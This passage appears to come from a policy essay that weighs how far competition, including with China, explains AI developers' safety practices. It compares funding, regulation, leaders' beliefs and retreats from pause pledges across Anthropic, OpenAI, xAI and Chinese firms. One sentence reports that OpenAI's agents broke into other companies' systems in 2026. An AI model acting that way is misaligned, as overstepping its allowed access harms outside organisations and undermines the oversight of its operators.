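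Lighter safety rules would reduce America's lead over China far less than limits on development itself, though ChinaTalk doubts that those limits would eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. A 2% loss would leave a 9.8-fold advantage. Competition with China is therefore a much better argument against a long halt than against testing and disclosure.

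*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's first essay as proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony" rather than as an offer of cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's help with pacing while trying to widen the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

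During a state visit to Washington in September, the two governments did take steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would be a much more limited form of cooperation than verified limits on training.

### Competition among Chinese developers

Chinese companies face at least as much commercial pressure as American ones. Most of them give away their best models, which makes it hard to earn money from those models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains. If one company raised its prices to pay for more testing, customers could download a rival's model for free. A $2 million test would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion.

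Chinese developers are also short of chips. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A developer with few chips has to choose between testing one model and training the next, while a rival with a larger supply can more easily do both. Z.ai and MiniMax are publicly listed, so they must also satisfy shareholders.

All these conditions could reduce safety work, but there doesn't appear to be a documented case of a Chinese developer cutting a test because a rival was catching up. That may be because Chinese developers don't publish pause pledges or say how long their tests last, so outsiders would not see such a cut. In the best-documented decision, Z.ai instead delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for security testing, even though it has shareholders and competitors.

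### Are the two countries in the same race?

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal in AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and Stephen Cave warned that race rhetoric could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a national effort in China to race to superintelligence. If he is right, American developers who cite China as a reason not to slow down may be helping to create such a race.

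*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. A lead of a few months on one kind of model may not turn into military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and the ability to use new technology.

Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it, so democracies must stay ahead. This argument does not depend on China already seeking superintelligence, because Chinese developers could reach dangerous capabilities while pursuing cheaper products, and the government's aims could change once it saw what the models could do.

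American and Chinese AI developers compete commercially, whatever their governments want. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in response to Amodei that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. A Chinese company can put pressure on an American one by trying to sell more software, without seeking global dominance, and that pressure would mainly affect prices and convenience.

### How much competition explains

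American developers face the same Chinese rivals and largely the same laws, so comparing them with one another keeps those conditions mostly constant. The table shows how well the main explanations fit what developers have done.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anthropic and OpenAI made some safety commitments depend on rivals | Developers with the same rivals behave very differently |
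| Funding | Mistral and the Chinese start-ups have less money and publish less safety work | xAI and Meta have plenty of money and do less than the three leaders |
| Regulation | Companies wrote fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached | California's law covers both Anthropic and xAI |
| Closeness to the frontier | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind restrict and test their models most | xAI shared first place on a major leaderboard while doing little visible safety work |
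| Leaders' beliefs | Anthropic's founders set out to make AI safer, while Mistral's leaders play down severe risks | Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for pacing, but xAI has no evident safety team of any size |

xAI is the most awkward case for any explanation based on a single cause. It has money, strong models, American rivals and a founder who talks about the danger, yet its safety effort looks closer to Mistral's than to Anthropic's. What a company's leaders choose to fund and whom they hire seem to matter a great deal, and their public statements are a poor guide to either.

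Competition better explains what the leaders have in common. Four companies with different owners and histories all retreated from promises to pause, which suggests a shared cause. But the promises had also become more expensive. If a six-month pause would cost a company $5 billion, and the chance of having to pause rose from 2% when it made the promise to 50% three years later, the expected cost would rise from $100 million to $2.5 billion, even with no change in its rivals. The two causes are hard to separate because rivals also make a pause more expensive, since customers can switch to them during it.

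Legal risk could be a third cause of the retreat, though fear of fines is unlikely to account for most of it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less, and Anthropic rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect. However, OpenAI added its competitor clause more than eight months before the law applied. Both companies have also published separate documents for legal purposes, including a framework that OpenAI (2026) wrote to explain its compliance with California's law and the European code.

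OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is the most informative case because the company's circumstances changed little apart from two new safety concerns. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and its next model looked more dangerous. Its owners, leaders and main rivals were the same in August as in June, and so was California's law. The company then accepted delays that it could have tried to avoid, while Anthropic competed for the same customers and investors. An accident that outsiders could see apparently outweighed the pressure to keep up, at least for a few weeks.

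Competition seems to have most clearly affected both the promises developers make about future models and the safeguards that annoy customers. There is less evidence that it made the leading American companies reduce their total safety effort, and their visible testing and the access they give outsiders have grown since 2025. They might have done even more without rivals, but there is no way to observe that.

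Competition explains little of the gap between the three American leaders and the Chinese developers, because both groups face a lot of it. The gap is easier to explain by the fact that Chinese companies have less money, fewer chips and no legal duty to publish how they handle severe risks. But money and legal duties don't guarantee much safety work, as Meta and xAI show.
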